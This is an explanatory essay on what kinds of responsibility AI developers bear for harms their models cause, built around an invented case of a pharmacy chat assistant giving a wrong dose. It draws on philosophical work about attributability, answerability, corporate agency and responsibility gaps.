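# What kind of responsibility AI developers bear toward the people their systems affect

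## What does it mean to say that an AI developer is responsible?

An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains an AI model and decides how to test and release it. A model gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, so nobody writes out in advance what it will do in each situation. Other businesses and public bodies build the model into their own products, which reach people who may never have heard of the developer.

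When an AI product does harm, somebody usually says the developer is responsible. This can mean that the company caused the harm, should explain itself, should pay, or failed in a duty. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about these meanings, mostly with individual people in mind. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* why these ideas of responsibility are harder to apply to AI. Systems that learn their behaviour are harder to predict than ordinary software, and because many people help build and run them, it is hard to trace an outcome fairly to any one person.

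### A wrong dose

In an invented case, a pharmacy puts a chat assistant on its website, built on a developer's model. A patient asks how often to take a tablet that the doctor prescribed for once a week, and gets the answer "once a day." The patient follows this advice and ends up in hospital.

A harm is attributable to an agent when it is that agent's doing and reflects on it. Suppose the pharmacy had loaded a misprinted leaflet into the assistant, and the model repeated it faithfully. The developer's product played a part, but the mistake reflects on the pharmacy. If instead the developer's tests had shown the model confusing weekly with daily doses, and the company sold it to pharmacies anyway, the injury would reflect the developer's choice. Porter and colleagues hold that a harm is morally attributable to an agent only if the agent caused it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably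 have foreseen the result. For some harms, there may be nobody who meets such conditions, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

An agent is answerable when it owes a justification to someone entitled to ask for one. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, points out that "Why are you so short?" can at most be a request for causes, since it makes no sense to demand that people justify their height. An engineer who explains how the model confused a week with a day is also giving only causes. The patient is asking the company to justify releasing a model that makes this mistake. The company may have a good answer. Perhaps it tried thousands of dosing questions, found one error and told the pharmacy to have a pharmacist check every reply. So a developer can be answerable without having done anything wrong. Smith counts people as answerable even when nobody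 is in a position to demand a justification. But much of the dispute about companies is over who is in that position, so it makes sense to include the person asking in the definition.

An AI developer is liable to sanction when others may rightly impose a burden on it for what it did. Money paid to the patient for hospital bills and lost wages is redress. A fine or punishment from a public authority is a penalty, and the patient may receive none of the money. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, counts legal orders as well as compensation and punishment. In the pharmacy case, that might be an order to stop offering the model for medical advice.

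The answers to these questions can differ. The developer might settle the patient's claim without explaining anything, explain itself fully and owe nothing, or pay a large fine while the patient gets no money or explanation.

The distinctions come from moral philosophy. In 1996 Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability, and Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, retells an example that illustrates the difference. A vicious criminal was himself abused as a child. His cruelty is attributable to him because it expresses what he stands for. Yet when people consider his childhood, they tend to pity him and doubt whether he deserves full blame and punishment. David Shoemaker added answerability in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* summarises his view, attributability concerns an agent's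 character, answerability its judgements about what there is reason to do, and accountability its regard for other people. Smith replies that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Both were writing about persons, and their accounts apply less naturally to a company.

### Who is involved, and what each of them controls

The developer chooses the training data, tests the model before release, tells business customers what it is fit for, and can change or withdraw it later. The pharmacy is the deployer, meaning the business or public body that uses a developer's model in its own product or service. It chose this model over others, and it decides which questions the assistant may take and whether a pharmacist reads the replies before they go out. However, it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

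The user types the question and can check the answer against the label on the box. In the example the user is also the person harmed, but they can be different people. If a daughter had asked on her father's behalf, he would have been injured without ever using the assistant. If the patient faints while driving and hits a cyclist, the cyclist is a bystander who had no say in any of it. The term "affected person" covers all of them, since it means anyone whose interests an AI system affects. A regulator is a public authority that can demand documents and punish breaches of its rules, but it can act only on what it finds out.

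The AI assistant is not on this list of actors. Porter and colleagues treat AI systems as neither legal persons nor moral agents because, they argue, the systems cannot choose to act otherwise. They also warn that people and institutions can avoid their own responsibility by talking about transferring it to a machine.

### Hart's sea captain

Most writers who distinguish the meanings of "responsible" start from a list that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart published in 1967 and reprinted the next year in his book *Punishment and Responsibility*. He introduces it with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer reproduces in her chapter of *Hart on Responsibility*, edited by C. Pulman. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that was his job. He drank every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always blamed the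 winter storms. Despite rumours of insanity, doctors found him responsible for his actions. Criminal and civil courts both held him responsible, and he remains morally responsible for the deaths.

Hart finds four senses in the story:

- **Role-responsibility** is a matter of the duties that come with a position. Hart applies the idea loosely. If two friends on a climbing trip agree that one will see to the food and the other to the maps, each has a role. A developer and a pharmacy could divide the work of keeping doses right in much the same way, by contract.
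- **Causal responsibility** is simply being a cause, and storms can have it as well as captains.
- **Capacity-responsibility** is what the doctors were examining: whether a person can understand, reason and exercise self-control.
- **Liability-responsibility** is being open to punishment, to a duty to pay, or to moral blame.

Showing that someone caused a harm does little to settle whether they are to blame. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. In the pharmacy, the model's error, the lack of a pharmacist's check and the patient's trust in the reply were together enough to produce the injury, and if any one had been missing, the other two would not have been enough. The developer, the pharmacy and the patient are therefore all causes, but nobody would conclude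 that all three are to blame. Causal responsibility matters here only as one part of attributability.

Capacity-responsibility can be left out. Porter and colleagues omit it from their version of the list because they assume that individual people, including those who make up an institution, have the relevant capacities. That seems right for AI companies, since nobody defends a developer by claiming that its executives lacked the mental capacity to be responsible. Hart's liability corresponds closely to liability to sanction, and role-responsibility appears below as the duty to prevent harm.

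Hart's list has no separate heading for answerability. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, considers this omission a fault. He takes up the philosopher J. R. Lucas's complaint that traditional accounts focus too much on blame, when in ordinary life people often want to know who is responsible so that they can ask that person a question. For Gardner, responsibility in its most basic sense is the ability to offer a justification or an excuse, even a poor one, for what one did. The patient in the hospital bed, for example, may want an explanation before money, or instead of it.

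### Before the harm and after it

A ship's captain has duties before anything goes wrong, and he can be judged afterwards if the ship is wrecked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* calls such duties prospective responsibility and the judgement of past conduct retrospective responsibility. In one of its examples of prospective responsibility, a doctor is responsible for prescribing the right drug and the patient for taking it correctly. If a pharmacy's chat assistant comes between them, someone also has to test the model on dosing questions, warn the pharmacy about its weaknesses and correct it when complaints come in.

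Attributability, answerability and liability to sanction all concern something that has already happened, either a harm or a decision. Very often, a developer is responsible in these senses because it failed in one of those earlier duties. Porter and colleagues concede that the extent of the moral duty to protect people from AI systems can be unclear, and two people who disagree about how much testing a developer owed will also disagree about whether to blame it for the wrong dose.

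Someone can owe compensation for harm without having breached any duty of care. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a customer, John, who slips in Jane's shop and breaks a vase. He could have avoided the risk only by staying out of the shop, yet most people think he owes Jane something. One of them has to bear the loss, and John's visit created the risk, so he must pay even though he isn't to blame. Lawyers call a legal duty to pay for harm without proof of fault "strict liability". Whether AI developers should also have to pay for harm that wasn't their fault is a serious question.

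A company can also face a penalty when nobody has suffered harm. Porter and colleagues tie legal liability to harm that has occurred, but they consider only criminal and civil liability, not public law. Under public law, a regulator may be able to fine a developer for skipping a safety check even if no patient took a wrong dose.

The word has one more use, in phrases such as "a responsible company". Hart explains it as a disposition to take one's duties seriously. Boxer thinks this is a separate sense, partly because its opposite is "irresponsible", and only someone with duties to neglect can be irresponsible. A developer that calls itself responsible is usually claiming this virtue. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't settle what the company owes the injured patient.

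### Two meanings of "accountability"

Calls for accountability are common in debates about AI, but the word has two established meanings that are easy to confuse. In moral philosophy that follows Watson, to be accountable is to be open to blame and the adverse treatment that goes with it, which is close to what "liability to sanction" means here.

Political scientists use "accountability" to mean a procedure. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. A forum is a person or body that can question the actor and judge its answers, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as bad publicity. Bovens insists on possible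 consequences because they separate being held to account from a "non-committal provision of information". If the developer of the pharmacy's model publishes a transparency report, which describes a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards, the report is useful to any forum that wants to question the developer. But Bovens would not call publication alone accountability, because accountability also requires a particular forum and the possibility of consequences.

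Translation makes the confusion worse. Bovens notes that French, German, Spanish and Dutch, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of "accountability" distinct from "responsibility". This is awkward for European law, which has to work in all four. It is safest to use "accountability" only when reporting authors who use it, and otherwise to name the sense meant.

The table applies the three senses of responsibility to the pharmacy case. The last column lists the nearest available legal instruments, none of which is an exact match.

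| Sense | What it requires of the developer | Who can invoke it | Nearest legal instrument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attributability | No action; the harm must trace back to a choice that was the developer's own | Anyone judging the case, including the patient, the pharmacy and the public | A court's finding that the developer was at fault and caused the injury |
| Answerability | Giving its reasons for that choice and taking questions about them | Someone entitled to ask, such as a regulator or a court; the patient's own entitlement is open to dispute | Duties to publish transparency reports and to report incidents |
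| Liability to sanction | Bearing a cost or obeying an order | The injured person, for redress; a public authority, for a penalty | A lawsuit for damages; a fine, a prosecution or an order to stop |

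## Are these three kinds of responsibility or one, and can a company bear them?

Philosophers disagree about whether attributability, answerability and liability to sanction are three kinds of responsibility or one. The answer affects what the pharmacy's developer still owes after it has explained itself or paid. Most of the argument concerns human beings. A company has no feelings, so whether it can be responsible in any of these senses is a further question.

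### Watson's two faces of responsibility

Gary Watson wrote his 1996 essay "Two Faces of Responsibility" partly in reply to the philosopher Susan Wolf, who rejected the idea that people are responsible for whatever actions express their deepest selves. If that were all responsibility involved, she argued, blaming a person for a bad act would only identify the faulty part, like blaming a bent axle for the noise a car makes.

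Watson answered that people judge one another in two ways, as Shoemaker (2020) recounts in *Responsibility: The State of the Question*. The first is attributability, which involves judging what someone values, as when we call her cruel or generous. An object such as an axle has no values, so it cannot be judged this way. The second is accountability, which involves the demands people make of one another. Someone who breaks a legitimate demand that she could have met is accountable for it. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy describes Watson's test for accountability as whether it is fair to impose sanctions on her. Watson made attributability a condition of accountability, so nobody can be accountable for an act that reveals nothing about her values. He also allowed that groups can be responsible. *Holding others responsible* quotes his description of a relationship in which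 "an individual (or group) is responsible to others for something".

Suppose the pharmacy's developer saw the dosing errors in its tests and released the model anyway, because a rival was about to release one. That choice shows the company's priorities, and on Watson's account people can judge the company for them. To hold it accountable, they would also have to show that it owed patients more care and could have provided it.

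### Shoemaker's three kinds

David Shoemaker thinks there are more than two kinds of responsibility. In a 2011 paper, he criticized followers of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who explain responsibility through the reasons a person could give for an action or attitude. One of his examples is a serial killer's mother who judges her son to be worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Shoemaker says it would be pointless to ask her to justify this, because her love doesn't rest on reasons. But her love shows what sort of person she is, so it is attributable to her even though she isn't answerable for it.

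Shoemaker separates answerability from accountability with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In one, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, although they are her least favourite flower and she keeps dropping hints. She is disappointed and eventually stops hinting. In the other, she finds out that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker holds that George is only answerable for the carnations. He is accountable for the affairs, because they break a basic demand of the marriage and Martha's response is a sanction.

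In *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), Shoemaker ties each kind of responsibility to a separate capacity: attributability to character, answerability to judgement, and accountability to regard for others. Character, meaning what a person cares about and is committed to, calls for admiration or disdain. Judgement, the ability to weigh reasons, calls for approval or disapproval. Regard calls for gratitude or anger, and requires enough empathy to see and feel things from another person's side.

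Shoemaker's evidence in *Blameworthy but Unblamable* (2019) comes from people who have some of these capacities and lack others. A psychopath who enjoys hurting people has a cruel character, so disdain is fitting. But he may be unable to weigh other people's interests as reasons or to feel what they feel, in which case he is neither answerable nor accountable. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may have plenty of empathy and a settled character, yet find it too hard to make abstract judgements about reasons. She would then be accountable without being answerable. Some people with clinical depression have full regard for others, but their attitudes don't reflect what they really care about.

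Talbert (2016), in a review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains why Shoemaker's standard for answerability is so demanding. An answerable person must be able to say why she did something instead of not doing it, so she must be able to see the reasons against doing it. Talbert has doubts about the results, pointing out that when people call a psychopath cruel, they disapprove of him partly because of the judgements he tends to make.

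### Smith's case for a single kind

Angela Smith's 2012 reply addresses the cases from the 2011 paper. She doubts that the mother's love is without reasons. A woman who had given the boy up for adoption at birth and never seen him again would presumably not feel it, so the love seems to respond to a shared history. Smith concedes that she cannot prove this and that examples won't settle the matter.

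Smith has a better argument against Shoemaker's test for attributability. In 2011 he counted a trait as attributable to a person if it is central to her motives and helps explain her attitudes about value. Obsessive-compulsive disorder can also meet that test. Yet if someone calls Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend in hospital, then learns that he has a severe form of the disorder, they will take the word back. Smith explains that "coward" criticized how Joe weighed his reasons, and that the criticism no longer applies once we learn he isn't answerable for staying at home. When we attribute a fault to someone, we already treat it as appropriate to ask them for a justification.

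Smith changes the story of George and Martha so that one year Martha loses patience and resentfully asks George why he bothers, since she doesn't like carnations. George is the same man and has done the same thing, so it would be odd if her outburst changed the kind of responsibility he bears. The affairs deserve a harsher response because they are a worse failing.

*Answerability without Answers* (Hubbs 2013) defends her side against the charge that it is pointless to demand reasons from people who have none. Hubbs borrows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that "Why?" can be a proper question even when the honest reply is "for no reason". A man who knows that his racist attitudes have no support can still be asked to justify them, and they are faulty because he can't.

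Smith seems right about the marriage, because the way a victim happens to react is weak evidence for a separate kind of responsibility. But her paper came out three years before Shoemaker's book, and the argument from capacities is harder for her to answer. If a woman with an intellectual disability hurts someone and can feel what she has done, some anger at her may be fair even though she could never have set out the reasons for and against doing it. Smith would have to say either that the woman is answerable after all or that the anger is a mistake, and both are hard to accept.

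### What the dispute changes for a developer

If Smith is right, a developer cannot accept that a wrong dose was its fault and treat the request for reasons as a separate matter, because whatever makes the fault its own also makes the request appropriate. She also holds people answerable for much of what they fail to notice, because their oversights tend to show what they think is important. On her view, a developer that never thought of testing dosing questions would be answerable for that, and "nobody considered it" would be a poor answer that didn't excuse the developer from giving a better one. Who has the standing to demand that answer is a separate issue.

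If Shoemaker is right, each kind of responsibility must be assessed separately. A developer might explain its decision very well and still have shown too little regard for patients. It might also lack the capacity that one kind requires, and so be responsible only in the other two senses. This second possibility matters much more for companies than for most adults.

Neither theory settles who should pay fines or damages. Shoemaker's accountability is about anger, which is different from a sanction. Rudy-Hiller, in *It's (almost) all about desert*, traces most disputes in this field to whether responsibility involves wrongdoers deserving to suffer. He argues that resentment differs in kind from a sanction, because people can't decide to resent someone but do decide to punish, and because punishing requires an authority that equals lack over one another. Smith allows that legal punishment may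 have extra conditions, and the legal philosopher Antony Duff, in *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, also separates answering from being liable. Liability to sanction therefore needs its own justification, whichever theory is right.

### Whether a company can act for reasons

Peter French argued in 1979 that companies are moral persons because they have what he called a corporate internal decision structure. This structure consists of a chart of positions and reporting lines, and rules, usually contained in company policy, for recognising when a decision counts as the company's. When a decision passes through this structure, French thought, the company has acted for its own reasons. For example, if the release committee approves a model under the company's procedure, the company has released it, whereas an engineer who approves it over lunch has only expressed an opinion.

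Critics replied that real decisions often bypass the chart, and that the intentions still belong to the people in it. Christian List and Philip Pettit answer the second objection, starting from the fact that a group can reach a judgement that none of its members holds. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) illustrates this with a court of three judges, but a release committee would illustrate it just as well.

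Suppose a developer's safety policy allows release only if the model makes few enough errors, the warnings to customers are adequate and the company can withdraw the model quickly. A committee votes on whether each condition is met, and the results determine whether the company can release the model.

| | Few enough errors? | Adequate warnings? | Quick to withdraw? | Release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
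| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee, following the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every member thinks the model should not be released, yet the committee releases it. If they voted directly on release instead, the company would accept all three of its own conditions but reject what follows from them. Shoemaker reports Pettit's argument that a group under pressure to stay consistent over time, and to be credible to outsiders, has good reason to reason as a body. In practice, three people who saw this result would probably talk again, but the example still shows that a company's judgement can differ from its members' judgements.

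Being an intentional agent is not enough to make a company responsible. List defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has goals and acts on both, and he admits that even a thermostat fits. He argues that a company has to meet the same conditions for responsibility as a person. Wanting someone to be responsible doesn't make anyone so, as he shows with a freak stampede in which neither the pedestrians nor the authorities did anything wrong. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 and almost two hundred people died, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, yet nobody was found legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. On List's view, that gap alone doesn't make the company responsible.

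### List's conditions applied to a developer

List, building on his work with Pettit, sets three conditions. Suppose the developer has a published safety policy, a release committee and a written record of its decisions.

**Moral agency** requires that the company be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and be guided by those judgements. A safety policy supplies the standards if it covers harm to other people as well as risk to the business, but publishing the policy does little to show that the company is guided by it. Better evidence would be a committee with the power to stop a release and a record of using it. A developer that overrides its committee may still meet the condition, because List requires the capacity to be guided by moral judgements, and people who have that capacity are responsible even when they ignore their consciences.

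To be responsible for a choice, the company must have the information it needs to assess that choice, or reasonable access to it. Test results presented to the committee would meet this condition. A developer that skipped an obvious test could have had the results, so it can't plead ignorance. A developer has a better excuse if no test available at the time would have revealed the problem.

The company must have chosen freely, which means that it had alternatives and that its own decision made the difference. Waiting is nearly always an alternative, though competition makes it expensive. Minutes showing that the committee considered a delay and voted against it would be strong evidence of a free choice. If an employee released the model by mistake while the committee was still deliberating, the release would be more like a muscle spasm than an act of the company, though the weak controls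 that allowed it could still be the company's doing.

A well-organised AI developer probably meets all three, but a chaotic one may not. This creates an awkward incentive, since a company could escape moral responsibility by being badly run. List therefore suggests that the law should require powerful groups in high-stakes fields to show that they are fit to be held responsible before they may operate. Under that rule, if the ferry company was not fit to be held responsible, it should not have been allowed to run a ferry. *Regulation Enables* (Williams, 2018) makes a related argument that well-designed regulation helps companies operate in ways society can accept.

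### A company cannot feel remorse

The philosopher Michael McKenna doubts that any of this is enough. In his view, blame is part of a conversation. A person who resents a wrong is asking the wrongdoer to recognise what he did, and only a being that can itself feel resentment and guilt understands the request. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply that a company can respond to its own wrongdoing in all the ways a person who feels guilt does. It can conclude that it acted wrongly, stay focused on that, apologise and change its ways.

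Shoemaker sides with McKenna because he thinks angry people want remorse most. Feeling remorse means seeing the injury through the victim's eyes and being pained by it, and he thinks nothing in a company could do this. His example is BP after the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion, which killed eleven workers in 2010. If BP had apologised at length and someone wondered whether it was sincere, there would be nothing to find out beyond the company's decisions and actions.

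He concludes that companies are answerable but not accountable. They can weigh reasons and change policy, so people can sensibly protest against what they do and demand that they stop. He calls them only "somewhat" attributable, because they keep commitments over time but don't care about anything. *Responsibility of Groups* goes further, holding that a group that can act intentionally and make evaluative judgements is responsible at least in the sense of attributability.

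There are reasons to doubt the part about anger. Talbert notes that people are angry with the dead, and with hardened criminals who will never listen, and their anger doesn't seem misplaced. If so, a patient's anger at an AI developer could be fitting even though the developer will never respond with remorse. Shoemaker also concedes that people may want sincerity more than pain, and that a company could show sincerity by binding itself in advance to a response that starts automatically when it does wrong and costs it heavily. For a developer, this might mean an irrevocable commitment to withdraw a model and compensate patients once an outside body confirms a specified kind of injury. Shoemaker insists that such a commitment must be more than a cost of doing business, and he thinks companies would have to do far more than they do now.

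The missing remorse has little bearing on the law. Shoemaker explicitly leaves out criminal and civil responsibility, and mentions that BP paid over $42 billion under those headings.

### Whether blaming the company lets people off or makes them pay

Some critics fear that holding a company responsible lets its executives avoid responsibility. List replies that neither the company's responsibility nor the individual's cancels the other. People can be responsible for carrying out the company's decisions, for authorising them as directors or owners, or for designing the organisation that produced them. A committee member also can't escape responsibility by pointing out that the vote was unanimous and her own made no difference. By that reasoning, nobody who votes with a large majority would be responsible for the result. List suggests the same test for causes that Porter and colleagues use,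 under which her vote counts if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. It is still difficult to divide responsibility for one harm among many contributors.

The opposite worry is that sanctions on a company harm people who did nothing wrong. After a large fine, shareholders may lose money and junior staff may lose their jobs. List proposes sanctions on the company's assets and restrictions on its operations, but people own those assets and depend on those operations. This is a serious objection to some penalties, but it is weaker against redress. When a patient is injured, an innocent person is already bearing a loss. Moving that loss to a company that profited from the model is easier to defend than adding a punishment. The objection also concerns the side effects of a sanction, so the company may still have done wrong.

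### If companies are not moral agents

Liability to sanction would be least affected if companies cannot do moral wrong. McKenna himself accepts that people may make a company pay for damage it caused. A court can impose strict liability, or order a developer to withdraw a model, without deciding whether the company has a conscience. But a company that cannot do moral wrong cannot deserve to suffer for it, so penalties such as fines would have to be justified by deterrence or public protection.

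Attributability would still apply to companies as a legal device. The law already treats companies as artificial persons with their own obligations, and it can count a committee's decision as the company's. Moral judgement would apply to individuals, for choices that were really theirs. In the voting example, all three members opposed the release, so the person to judge is most likely whoever designed a procedure that could overrule them all.

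Answerability would also pass to individuals, each of whom could explain only part of the decision. The law could still require the company to state its reasons. But if the committee had reached its decision as in the table, the stated reasons would be that the model made few errors, carried adequate warnings and could be withdrawn quickly, even though no committee member believed all three.

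## When can a harm done by an AI system be attributed to its developer?

A company may be able to act for reasons and still bear no responsibility for a particular injury. To be responsible, it must have caused the injury, acted voluntarily, and been able to reasonably foresee the result. Porter and colleagues call the last two conditions control and knowledge. AI developers seem to meet neither. In the pharmacy case, the developer didn't choose the words "once a day", and when it released the model it couldn't have known that this patient would read them.

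### Matthias and Sparrow on the responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, described this problem in 2004. The Irish Times (2023) quotes the lecturer John Danaher, who called the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal", though a large literature has since grown out of it. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for what it does. If the brakes fail without warning, the operator lacked the control that responsibility requires, and people turn to the manufacturer. For machines that learn, Matthias argues as follows:

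1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and they cannot control what they cannot predict.
2. The maker and the operator of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict its future behaviour.
3. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be morally responsible or legally liable.
4. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

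Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined an aircraft that chooses its own targets and bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He assumed that a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, and he considered three candidates. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose badly, and a weapon that makes its own choices will make some that they never intended. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not pick the target. The machine picked the target, but it cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that none of the three is responsible, and that armies therefore should not use these weapons.

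Matthias's first premise is the weak one. A dog's owner cannot predict which passer-by the dog will bite, but she can keep it on a lead. Likewise, a developer that cannot predict its model's individual replies can still stop the model from answering questions about doses, or refuse to sell it to pharmacies. Sparrow's excuse for the programmers is also weaker outside an army, because the developer warns the pharmacy that buys the model, but the person endangered is a patient who never saw the warning or agreed to the risk.

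Matthias seems to have shifted his focus away from prediction. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

### Four gaps instead of one

In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that there are four responsibility gaps and that Matthias had found only one. He had described the culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. A wrong dose might be an example if no test available at the time could have revealed the model's error.

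In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own conduct to one another. A pharmacist who defers to an AI assistant against her own judgement may be unable to tell the patient why she did. A public accountability gap is the same failure in government. For example, if a benefits office stops someone's payments on a model's recommendation, officials may be unable to explain the decision to the claimant or to parliament. An active responsibility gap arises before anyone is harmed, when the people who build or use a system are unaware of their duties or not equipped to carry them out. Engineers who never learn that pharmacies use their model have no reason to consider the effects of a wrong dose.

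Only the culpability gap bears directly on attributability. The two accountability gaps concern answerability, and the active responsibility gap concerns the duty to prevent harm. An argument that closes one gap can leave the others open. But the gaps are connected, because engineers who could easily have found out about the pharmacies can't later use their ignorance as an excuse.

### Tracing the harm back to the release

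A drunk driver may be physically unable to brake in time, but the crash is still attributable to him because he chose to drink and then drive. Many replies to Matthias likewise trace an AI system's harm to the developer's earlier choices about which training data to use, when to stop testing and whether to release the model. Porter and colleagues describe one version of this reply, in which the responsibility gap arises only in the minority of cases where a system behaves in ways nobody foresaw. Even then, the harm is attributable to the people and institutions that voluntarily took the risk of deploying the system. Whether they also deserve blame depends on whether they showed the people exposed to that risk the regard those people could reasonably expect.

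Whether a harm can be attributed to the developer depends on which earlier choice it is traced back to. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a fully automatic car factory where a person presses a button to start each production cycle. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car around the gap instead of halting. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, since they only ran a program that made them adaptable from the start. But he admits that it may be too much to hold the person at the button entirely responsible for a result she could neither foresee nor control. In the pharmacy case, the patient who typed a question is in the same position as that person. If the adaptability was in the program all along, the natural candidate for responsibility is whoever built the program and offered it for this use.

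Tracing therefore satisfies the control condition, but the developer must still have been able to foresee the type of harm when it released the model. The drunk driver is not excused by being unable to name his victim in advance, because he knew the type of harm that drunk drivers cause. Suppose the developer's tests found that the model confused weekly with daily doses once in ten thousand answers. This error can be fatal with methotrexate, which patients with arthritis take once a week. If pharmacies ask the model a million such dosing questions in a year, the developer should expect about a hundred wrong answers, although it cannot know who will receive them. Even without those tests, it had reason to look for this error, because pharmacists made it long before chat assistants existed.

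It is hard to say how broadly a foreseeable type of harm can be defined. Every developer knows that its model will sometimes be wrong, and if that were enough, every harm the model did would count as foreseen. A sensible limit is that the description must be specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, "the model may confuse dosing intervals" suggests testing for that error and having a pharmacist check the output. Courts have their own rules about foreseeability and defective products, and may draw the line elsewhere.

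There would still be a responsibility gap, but a much smaller one than Matthias described. Suppose the model gets every dose right except for one brand of tablet, for a reason researchers discover two years later. If the developer had tested dosing thoroughly and insisted on a pharmacist's check, it would have run a small risk it knew about in general terms. The injury would still be attributable to its decision to release the model, but that decision may not reflect badly on the developer. *What's my role?* makes a similar allowance for safety-critical systems, where some risk always remains and it may be unfair to hold a developer responsible for an accident if it exercised due diligence.

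### Supervising, taking responsibility and correcting the machine

Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that a self-driving car acts in a limited sense, but together with people who set its goals, supervise it and can stop or change it, rather than alone. In his view, its role is like a junior colleague's, so responsibility rests mainly with whoever is in charge of the joint effort. A driver who must watch the road and take over bears much of that responsibility, but more of it belongs to the manufacturer if the company monitors its cars and updates their software.

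Nyholm's account fits developers who run their models on their own computers, since they can monitor use and change the model quickly. It fits less well when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody at the company is then supervising it and the harm has to be traced back to the decision to publish. The account also gives companies a reason to put a human nominally in charge, which can be very unfair to that person.

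Trystan Goetze (2022) accepts that there may be nobody to blame and looks for a different kind of responsibility. Parents often feel that they must apologise and put things right when their child breaks a neighbour's window, even if they supervised the child properly. Goetze calls this kind of connection moral entanglement and thinks computing professionals have it with the systems they build. In Goetze's view, they ought to take responsibility for what those systems do, by explaining what happened and helping to repair the harm, whether or not they were at fault.

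This is an attractive account of how a decent engineer would respond. It supports answerability and perhaps redress, much as a customer who breaks a vase without being careless still owes the shopkeeper something. But it doesn't make the harm attributable to the developer in the sense that matters here, because entanglement requires neither control nor foresight. Entanglement also depends partly on how people see themselves and their work, and it isn't clear that a company has a view of itself.

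Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because people have several ways of holding someone responsible and at least one of them applies when an AI system does harm. They can demand reasons from the company, and they can also respond to the machine. In Porter and colleagues' summary of the argument, machines can themselves be responsible in a weak sense, and controlling, retraining and managing them counts as a sanction.

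Tigard is right that some response to a harm is nearly always available. But retraining a faulty model protects only future patients, not the one already harmed, and a developer would have good reason to retrain it even if nobody held the model responsible. If people call retraining a sanction on the machine, they may stop asking whether the company is responsible.

The case for sanctioning a machine is stronger when no company can be held responsible. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They propose treating it as maritime law treats a ship, which a court can seize and sell when the owner is out of reach. The developer in the pharmacy case can be found, so the proposal has little bearing on that case.

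### Many hands

Even if a model's behaviour were perfectly predictable, it could be hard to say who caused a wrong dose. A developer may have thousands of staff, and it also buys data from other firms and relies on code that volunteers wrote. *What's my role?* credits Dennis Thompson with introducing this "problem of many hands", which he later applied to the banking crisis of 2007 and the Gulf oil spill of 2010.

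Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its software had errors, its designers had removed safety hardware that earlier models had, and the manufacturer was slow to believe the hospitals. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists the four barriers to accountability she identified: many hands; bugs, which people excuse as unavoidable; scapegoating, in which people blame a convenient target; and ownership without liability, in which companies profit from software but disclaim responsibility for the harm.

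A developer can't excuse a harm just by pointing out that all software has bugs, because the bug that caused it may have been avoidable. Even though some bugs always remain, safety engineers still expect a developer to reduce them and to produce evidence that it did.

If a company can be responsible in its own right, a patient injured by its AI system can attribute the harm to the company without knowing which engineer wrote which line. Attribution is harder when several companies contributed to the system, because each can blame another. An engineer interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier, and thought that AI developers could also say they were "just using someone else's component".

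When nobody can determine how much each party contributed to a harm, the person closest to it often gets the blame. Writers on AI safety call such a person a "liability sink", or, where the burden is moral blame, a "moral crumple zone". In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. A court sentenced the car's safety driver for endangerment, while Uber settled with the family out of court and prosecutors said that the company was not criminally liable. Porter and colleagues agree that the driver was negligent, but object that she bore the liability alone when failings further up the chain of responsibility had contributed.

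### The pharmacy, one actor at a time

Porter and colleagues analyse responsibility by filling in the sentence "Actor A is responsible for occurrence O". For a given occurrence, they go through everyone involved and ask in which senses each is responsible. They mark a machine's outputs with an asterisk, as in a model's "decision*", to remind readers to look for the people behind them.

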